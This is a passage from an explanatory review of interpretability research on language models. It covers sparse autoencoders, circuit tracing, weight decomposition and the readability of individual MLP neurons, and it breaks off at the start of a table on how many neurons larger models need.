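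Herbst and colleagues examined neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues examined the layer's output after the chosen experts' results had been added together. That sum can be hard to interpret even if each expert has a clear role. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router's choice of tokens may explain some of the neurons' apparent specialisation.

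## Sparse autoencoders applied to ordinary language models

Most of the methods so far change a language model to make it easier to read. The most widely used alternative leaves the model unchanged, so it loses no performance, and trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity in a more readable form. The rewritten activity may not be accurate enough to explain anything, however. An SAE also can't add structure to a model, so the method works only if ordinary training has already produced readable features that are hidden in superposition.

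### How a sparse autoencoder works

At a chosen point in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, each token has a list of numbers, x. The SAE turns x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

```
f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
```

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activity, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. Together the columns form the dictionary. Researchers call its entries features, in the hope that they match the properties the model itself represents. The SAE learns both matrices by gradient descent on this loss:

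```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)
```

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises activity in f, and λ sets the balance between them.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why the second term matters. When only A is present, at strength 1, the SAE can rebuild the point exactly by setting A to 1. It can also set B and E to 1.62 each, because their arrows lie on either side of A's and the sideways parts cancel. The penalty is λ in the first case and 3.24λ in the second, so training favours the correct answer. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when A is set to 0.9. Instead of using this penalty, some later SAEs, including the one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero.

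### From one layer to Claude

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) turned to SAEs after trying to build models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still had several meanings.

They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a text contains four equally common features, each followed by its own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore pushes the neuron toward responding to two features. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks could reach the same loss whether their neurons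 had one meaning or several, but those networks were trained on squared error, which language models don't use.

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. Its features were much more specific than the neurons, including separate features for DNA sequences and legal language.

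They wanted to describe both when a feature is active and how it affects the model's output. SAE training uses only the activity, so the effect on the output is an independent check. If a feature that is active on DNA also makes DNA-like tokens more likely, the SAE's loss did not require that match.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum activation, Claude said that it was the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour in the way its description suggests, but it tested only one of the millions of features.

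### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a list of features doesn't show. They used a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

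To trace a prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, add a correction for its errors, and keep the attention patterns from the original run. With these fixed, each feature affects later features only through multiplication and addition, so the researchers can calculate how much each one contributes to the answer. They draw the result as an attribution graph, remove the weak links, and test the explanation by changing features in the original model.

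For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step it did not write down.

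In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples captured a small part of what the model was doing. The one-quarter figure is based on their own judgment of what was satisfying rather than on a fixed test.

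The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out a more basic limit that its own graphs share. An attribution graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a particular prompt, but nobody can run it to compute the answer without the original model.

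### How much of the model is missing

The simplest check on an SAE is to put its rebuilt activity back into the model and measure the loss. Many papers report the result as the share of the loss "recovered":

```
recovered = (loss with activity removed − loss with SAE)
          ÷ (loss with activity removed − original loss)
```

The percentage of loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look excellent. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small language model to a loss of 2.71, and it had already reached 2.84 after 27% of its training. Suppose an SAE raised the finished model's loss to 2.84. If removing the activity that the SAE reconstructs left the model guessing evenly among its 50,277 tokens, a loss of 10.8, the SAE would recover 98% of the loss even though it erased the improvement from the last 73% of training.

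The two figures differ so much because most of the fall in loss comes early, when a model learns simple things such as which words are common. Later training reduces the loss much less, but it produces many of the abilities that people want to explain. Converting the loss into training compute, as in the 10% figure for GPT-4, shows the damage more clearly. That figure was for an SAE at only one layer. Tracing a circuit usually requires replacing several layers, and the errors can add up.

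Compute isn't a complete measure either. The model's own neurons rebuild its activity perfectly but may still be unreadable. An SAE that loses a lot of performance could still be useful if it captures the part someone cares about. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the features mean anything, which has turned out to be harder than measuring the loss.

### Good descriptions of an untrained network

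Researchers usually test SAE features by scoring automated descriptions of them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether features would still pass this test if the language model had learned nothing.

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

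- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same randomised model, but with the trained vectors for the tokens left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. An AI model wrote a description of each feature from the text that activated it most. The model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated the feature.

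In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also often rebuilt the activity of both versions about equally well. In the smallest models, the trained version had better descriptions, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The description scores therefore seem to become less informative in larger models, where people most need them.

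Activations in a network with random weights still have structure, because the text it receives has structure. The network turns the word "papers" into a similar pattern every time, and an SAE can give that pattern its own feature. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". Descriptions of these features could be accurate even though the network had learned nothing about either word. The control removed this regularity by giving each word a different vector every time it appeared.

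Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, it was concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks it covered more tokens in later layers, and some of these broad features still had good descriptions. The SAEs had captured something produced by training, but averaging scores across features hid it.

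So a good description score does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every SAE result with the result from a random network, but they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

### Nearly random dictionaries

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight kinds of evaluation to avoid relying on any one score. In its comparison of more than 200 SAEs, better results on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, did not reliably lead to better results on practical ones.

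Two of its tests concern particular concepts. Sparse probing picks the features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and checks how well they identify the concept in new texts. RAVEL measures whether editing features can change one fact without disturbing related ones. For example, a successful edit might copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

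Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the opposite control from Heap and colleagues. They kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE. In one version, each of the 73,728 dictionary directions started at random and had to stay close to where it started. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, this hardly affected the scores:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Directions kept near random ones |
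|---|---|---|
| Share of activity's variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damaging than it looks, because directions kept "close" to their starting points could still learn a lot. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts real feature meets that limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the real feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

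Stricter versions did worse. When the directions were frozen, the variation explained fell to 0.58, and RAVEL scores were about 0.6. The SAE could still learn when to activate each direction, which is what the descriptions are about. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the part that determines when each direction activates, only about 30% of the features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

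The result is most damaging for sparse probing, where one SAE with completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as its fully trained counterpart. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some feature by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the true features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it, especially rare ones.

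### Comparisons with simpler tools

If SAE features match what a model uses, they should be useful for practical tasks. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using two Gemma models. The first task was to detect a concept in text. SAEs did worse than a simple method that subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, then looks for the resulting direction in the model's activity on new text. The second task was to make the model write about a concept, and prompting the model to do so worked better than any method that changed its activity.

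Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. They hoped that a classifier built on a few meaningful SAE features would handle unfamiliar messages better than a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's raw activity. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new messages, and the SAE classifiers were clearly worse. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

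One reply is that these tests favour the simpler tools, which need someone to name the concept and collect examples of it first. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. This is a fair point, but to support it, defenders need to show that SAEs help people discover true and useful things they would otherwise have missed.

Some newer results are more favourable. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with the individual numbers in a model's own activity. They scored how distinctly each one responded to different categories, such as the 14 types of subject in a set of encyclopedia entries. On those entries, Gemma-2-2B's own activity scored 0.405 out of 1, an SAE with about 16,000 features scored 0.621, and one with about 65,000 scored 0.680. The score probably overstates how well SAEs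 do, because anything active for only one category gets full marks, which is easy for a feature that is rarely active.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They tried to stop a model recognising one category without affecting its recognition of the others. Two methods that weakened activity selectively worked better on SAE features than on the original activity in 78 of 80 comparisons. Completely switching off units worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40 comparisons, so the benefit depended on weakening activity selectively.

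SAEs have also been used commercially. In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire reported deploying SAE-based probes with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. The deployment shows that the features have a practical use, but a tool can work well without revealing how the model works.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features, but even a useful dictionary may not contain them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs, mostly on GPT-2, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

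Researchers took features from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then rebuilt the language model's activity better, the new feature had supplied missing information. If it did worse, the new feature usually overlapped with an existing one, so the SAE included the same information twice. Larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and the larger ones both added missing features and divided up the old ones differently.

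Some features split in larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues had found one for base64 text that became three, including one for letters and one for digits. Other features combined, which is more worrying. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one can have nine, one for each combination.

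An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by learning a combination such as "blue square", even if the model treats colour and shape as independent. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, the penalty for using both is 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A single "blue square" direction produces the same point at strength √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries. The number of concepts counted in the model would therefore depend on the size of the dictionary, and no size would give a more correct count.

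Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whichever autoencoder size suits the task. This works for finding a topic or steering a model. It works less well for circuits, because a circuit that treats "Einstein" as one part will look different from one that splits it into three. Some researchers who want a more definite set of parts have returned to neurons, and others have turned to the weights.

### Splitting up the weights

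An SAE describes the numbers that pass through a model, but the weights do the computing. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at Goodfire, therefore split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ... + Δ
```

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the piece doubles the first number in the input and adds the result to the second number in the output. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small. The pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, unlike the parts of a transcoder.

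There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, and the method looks for one in which the model needs only a few pieces for any token. A separate network estimates each piece's importance for that token, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant pieces and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. A piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength from fully off to fully on, while a piece with 1 must stay fully on. Other penalties keep the number of important pieces low and discourage pieces that do several jobs.

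The test's result depends heavily on which pieces are weakened. Suppose that one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, which would make them look unimportant, but switching off either one alone changes it by 5. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the method, tested mainly on toy models, tried random combinations. The new version also uses gradient descent to search for the combinations that do the most damage.

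Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 working pieces. About 205 of these pieces were important for a typical token.

| What they kept | Loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
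| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The figure in the last row is close to the 10% for GPT-4, but here the pieces replaced every attention and MLP matrix at once, in a much smaller model. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the "unimportant" pieces still contribute something.

The method also seemed to avoid the problem that Leask and colleagues had found. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. This stability is encouraging, though different runs may have found different pieces. The method had a smaller advantage over transcoders in other respects. Its pieces were about as readable as transcoder features, and they gave a better balance of accuracy and sparsity only when each method used its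 usual training objective.

The method adds most when applied to attention. Several heads in one layer attended to recent tokens, and much of that attention came from a single pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Removing the pair's contribution removed the attention to recent tokens in all of those heads. Studying one head at a time would have made this shared mechanism look like several separate ones.

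### A small circuit and a faithful one

After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces responsible in two ways. They first looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserved the answer when all the others were turned off. They then repeated the search, but required the answer to stay the same even when an adversary chose the strengths of the other pieces.

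| Circuit | Probability of "her" with the rest off | Probability with the rest set adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to follow. Four pieces give the next token the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb "lost" and suggest that a pronoun may follow. The circuit even works for "The lady lost". But it gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because it leaves out the parts that favour other words. Drori found a similar problem with circuits in sparse models.

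The larger circuit is more faithful, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all of it. It is discouragingly large for a three-word prompt in a small model. Its size suggests that some circuits look simple mainly because the test allowed researchers to leave parts out.

Adversarial testing may also be too strict, since it can exploit small effects that would never matter in practice. The decomposition as a whole withstood a short adversarial search fairly well, but a search eight times longer changed the model's predictions drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how well a good explanation should withstand such searches.

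They also tried to use what they had learned to edit the model. They found a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output direction so that the model would write "o" next and make a surprised face. The edit worked, which shows they had understood something about the piece. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects, and they had picked a task that looked easy. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project on the same model, found that training worked better when it changed only the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

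In a LessWrong post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter asked whether the approach depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. The reply was that it can find pieces that matter for almost every token, such as those used to attend to recent tokens, but would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model always used all of them.

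## The neurons of current large language models

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers thought the neurons of ordinary language models were unreadable, and in 2023 they had good evidence for this. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. The median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, Cammarata reports, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2, and about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

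Several 2026 studies of newer models reached much more favourable conclusions. If they are right, ordinary training already produces readable parts, with no loss of performance.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had been unfair to neurons. Earlier papers had used the MLP layer's output as their baseline, rather than the neurons' activity. The layer multiplies that activity by a matrix to get the output, which it adds to the residual stream. Each number in the output mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons, so it is unlikely to mean anything by itself.

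Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with sentences whose verb must agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activity.

Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons with RelP, which needs only one pass. An older method, integrated gradients, gradually changes the activity from its values on one sentence to its values on another and averages the effect over several steps, which is slow and often noisy. RelP replaces each curved function in the model with a multiplication that gives the same value on the current input. For example, the activation function SiLU, a smoother version of ReLU, turns 2 into 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplying by 0.88. RelP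 also holds the attention patterns fixed, as circuit tracing with transcoders does. These simplifications make each neuron's effect on the answer easy to calculate.

Using the neurons' activity instead of the layer's output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When RelP was used as well, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and switching them off removed nearly all the preference. SAE features did not give smaller circuits. The final tests used the original model, so RelP's approximations could not have inflated the scores.

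Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, so Arora and colleagues also repeated a test that Lindsey and colleagues had used on Claude, in which the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups found in Claude with transcoders.

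They then strengthened or weakened each group. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as their description implies. Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Adjusting the "state" group did not, so the role of its neurons remained unconfirmed, although their descriptions were sensible. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could usually make the model name the state instead of its capital.

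### One job per pole

These circuits show that some neurons are useful for explaining some answers. Cammarata makes a broader claim about nearly all the neurons in a model. The claim is about "poles", which come from the design of neurons in most current language models:

```
activation = SiLU(gate) × up
output     = activation × w
```

The gate and "up" are two different weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, and w is a fixed direction. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the gate controls whether the neuron is active, and "up" can make the activation positive or negative:

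| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

Positive activity adds w to the residual stream, and negative activity subtracts it. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles can have different jobs. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

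Counting poles makes the neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that detects ships when positive and tax law when negative counts as two clean poles, although it detects two unrelated things. Counting poles is still reasonable, because later layers receive opposite signals from the two poles and can distinguish them. With 90% of poles clean, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles if the clean poles were distributed at random.

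The figure also depends on how much of a neuron's weak activity researchers include. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the *Titanic* and more weakly to text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone could call this one loosely defined job or several jobs. Researchers can also set the cut-off in different ways. If a neuron's strongest activation is 10, one researcher might study everything above half the maximum, or 5, while another might study the top 1% of activations, which could include values as low as 2.

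Errors in the tools can also shift the figure in the opposite direction. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and included them partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more readable models have become. Applying the new audit to GPT-2 would show how much of the difference came from the model.

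### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The team works at Goodfire and includes Cammarata, so the paper is not an independent check, but it reports tests that the neurons could have failed.

The team first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

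Even a small rise in loss, such as this 2.9%, can represent a lot of training. In the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into pieces, the same percentage would raise the loss from 2.71 to 2.79, a level that took between 27% and 82% of the training compute to reach. The figure for Qwen could be very different, but the weak activations evidently have some effect.

In the second test, which concerned meaning, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it look similar. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Two texts with different subjects can belong to one mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.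 The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*NeuronScope* (2026) also divides a neuron's activity into modes, but by the meaning of the text. One AI agent proposes broad explanations, others split them into simple parts and group those parts, and a final agent revises each description according to how well it predicts the neuron's activity. Both methods count a neuron's meanings, which is more useful than testing whether it has only one, because a neuron with three well-described modes is readable even though it would fail that strict test.

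AI agents then wrote descriptions of the Qwen neurons, and Tigges and colleagues checked whether the descriptions were good enough to do three things.

An AI judge read a description of the neuron and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so a judge could do well with a description as vague as "American places". Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test.

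Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. The judge then labels 95 active passages and 495 inactive ones as active, so only 16% of the passages it labels active really are.

**Simulating activity.** The judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token, in text where it was very active. The team replaced the real activity with the predicted values and measured how much this repaired the damage from switching the neuron off. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that could be repaired, a simulation with this score would repair about 0.058.

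This test is harder than detection because it requires predicting how active the neuron is and checks the effect on the model. The comparison still matters because the neuron is known to be very active in these passages, so putting in the same high value every time would undo some of the damage without any description. The description is useful only to the extent that it improves on that result.

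Text written from the descriptions made neurons more active than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to do by luck, so the descriptions must have captured something that drives the neurons. But the test can't show that a description is complete. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, text full of references to Colorado could make it that active even if the description left out tornadoes.

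These tests are more convincing than asking whether a description sounds right. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) say that several interpretability methods, not just SAEs, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because they made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Meloux and colleagues therefore recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative. For neurons, one alternative is that a description only tracks which words are in the text, and the comparison that Heap and colleagues recommended for SAEs would help rule that out.

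### Reading what a neuron adds

Descriptions of a neuron usually cover when it is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes. Their work, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives some support from outside Goodfire.

The main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". The subjects are otherwise unrelated, so someone who saw only the input would call the neuron polysemantic. An earlier automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

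A neuron can add or subtract different amounts of only one direction, w. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what a direction means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the lens to show which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say.

The J-lens starts with a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token. That change affects the final layer at the same token and at every later one. For small changes the effect is close to linear, which means that a change twice as large has twice the effect, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it. The method averages these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. It then converts any activity h into scores for words:

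```
word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J × h))
```

W_U is the matrix the model uses at the end to turn the residual stream into token scores, and "norm" is the usual rescaling before that step. The lens essentially replaces the remaining layers with their average effect.

Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. In a made-up example, adding a direction raises the score of "John" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. It raises the score of "purple" by 2 in the first text and lowers it by 2 in the second. The averages are 2 for "John" and 0 for "purple", so the lens shows only "John".

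The lens can show words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count. As the model counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" inside it, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

### Three objections to neurons

With this tool and others, Shone and Dunlap revisited three reasons why researchers had given up on neurons.

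The first was that a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Neurons like the one for "John" therefore look confusing if you examine the inputs they respond to, but are clear if you examine what they output.

The second was that each layer seemed to represent concepts in its own way, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is a little surprising, because the J-lens uses a separate matrix for each layer to correct for changes in representation between layers. The changes may be real but small enough to leave most meanings recognisable.

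The third was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This turned out to be true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact about Texas might depend on neurons for Texas, cities and government, each of which a person could understand. People may therefore be able to recognise where a network stores some of the particular facts that Lillicrap and Kording described.

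The 1% figure is the most striking of these results and depends the most on the lens. Each entry in the lens corresponds to a single token, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several tokens. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Because it averages over contexts, a neuron's second effect could disappear, as "purple" did. These limits would make neurons look cleaner than they are. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off, a test that doesn't depend on the lens in the same way.

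The lens also covers only part of what models do. Most of a model's features lie outside the part of its activity that the lens describes well, according to the paper that introduced it. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using that part, it still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but lost its more complex reasoning. Many neurons may therefore do work that a word or two can't describe well.

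Researchers are still improving the method. In an informal October report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced some of the noise to a minority of text positions that distort the average. Their version sorts activity into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons as tools for auditing models.

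### Where the superposition might be

If neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still exist somewhere else. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. The argument applies to models that are near full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

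1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it was worth.
4. The weight-splitting method of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer working MLP pieces than there were neurons.

The second reason is that a transformer has far more neurons than residual stream dimensions. Each layer has its own neurons, but all the layers share one residual stream, so a typical 50-layer model has about 200 neurons for each of the stream's dimensions.

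The pentagon example helps explain the first reason. A neuron that reads from a crowded stream can remove false readings much as the threshold did in that example, because its gate stays closed unless the signal is strong enough. If unrelated features also shared neurons, the neurons' outputs would carry the errors into the next layer, which would add errors of its own.

The fourth reason is the most direct evidence, but it comes from one small language model and a new method. Because the method looks for a small number of pieces, it might also merge some that are separate. Another result weakly supports Linsefors's view. A toy network had seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would be a clear case of superposition in neurons. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of its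 inputs and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Evidence from an image classifier supports the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet and found that its neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components, the main directions in which its activity varies. AlexNet is much older than the language models in dispute and has no residual stream, so both results could be right.

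If Linsefors is right, the two recent research programmes studied different parts of the network. Many SAEs read the residual stream, where features overlap and a person can't use the individual numbers. A person could use a neuron's activity without first separating overlapping features. This would also explain why Arora and colleagues found neurons competitive only after they stopped measuring the layer's output, which has as few dimensions as the stream.

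### Larger models need more neurons

The sparsity result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* comes from a single model. A study by inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

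| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
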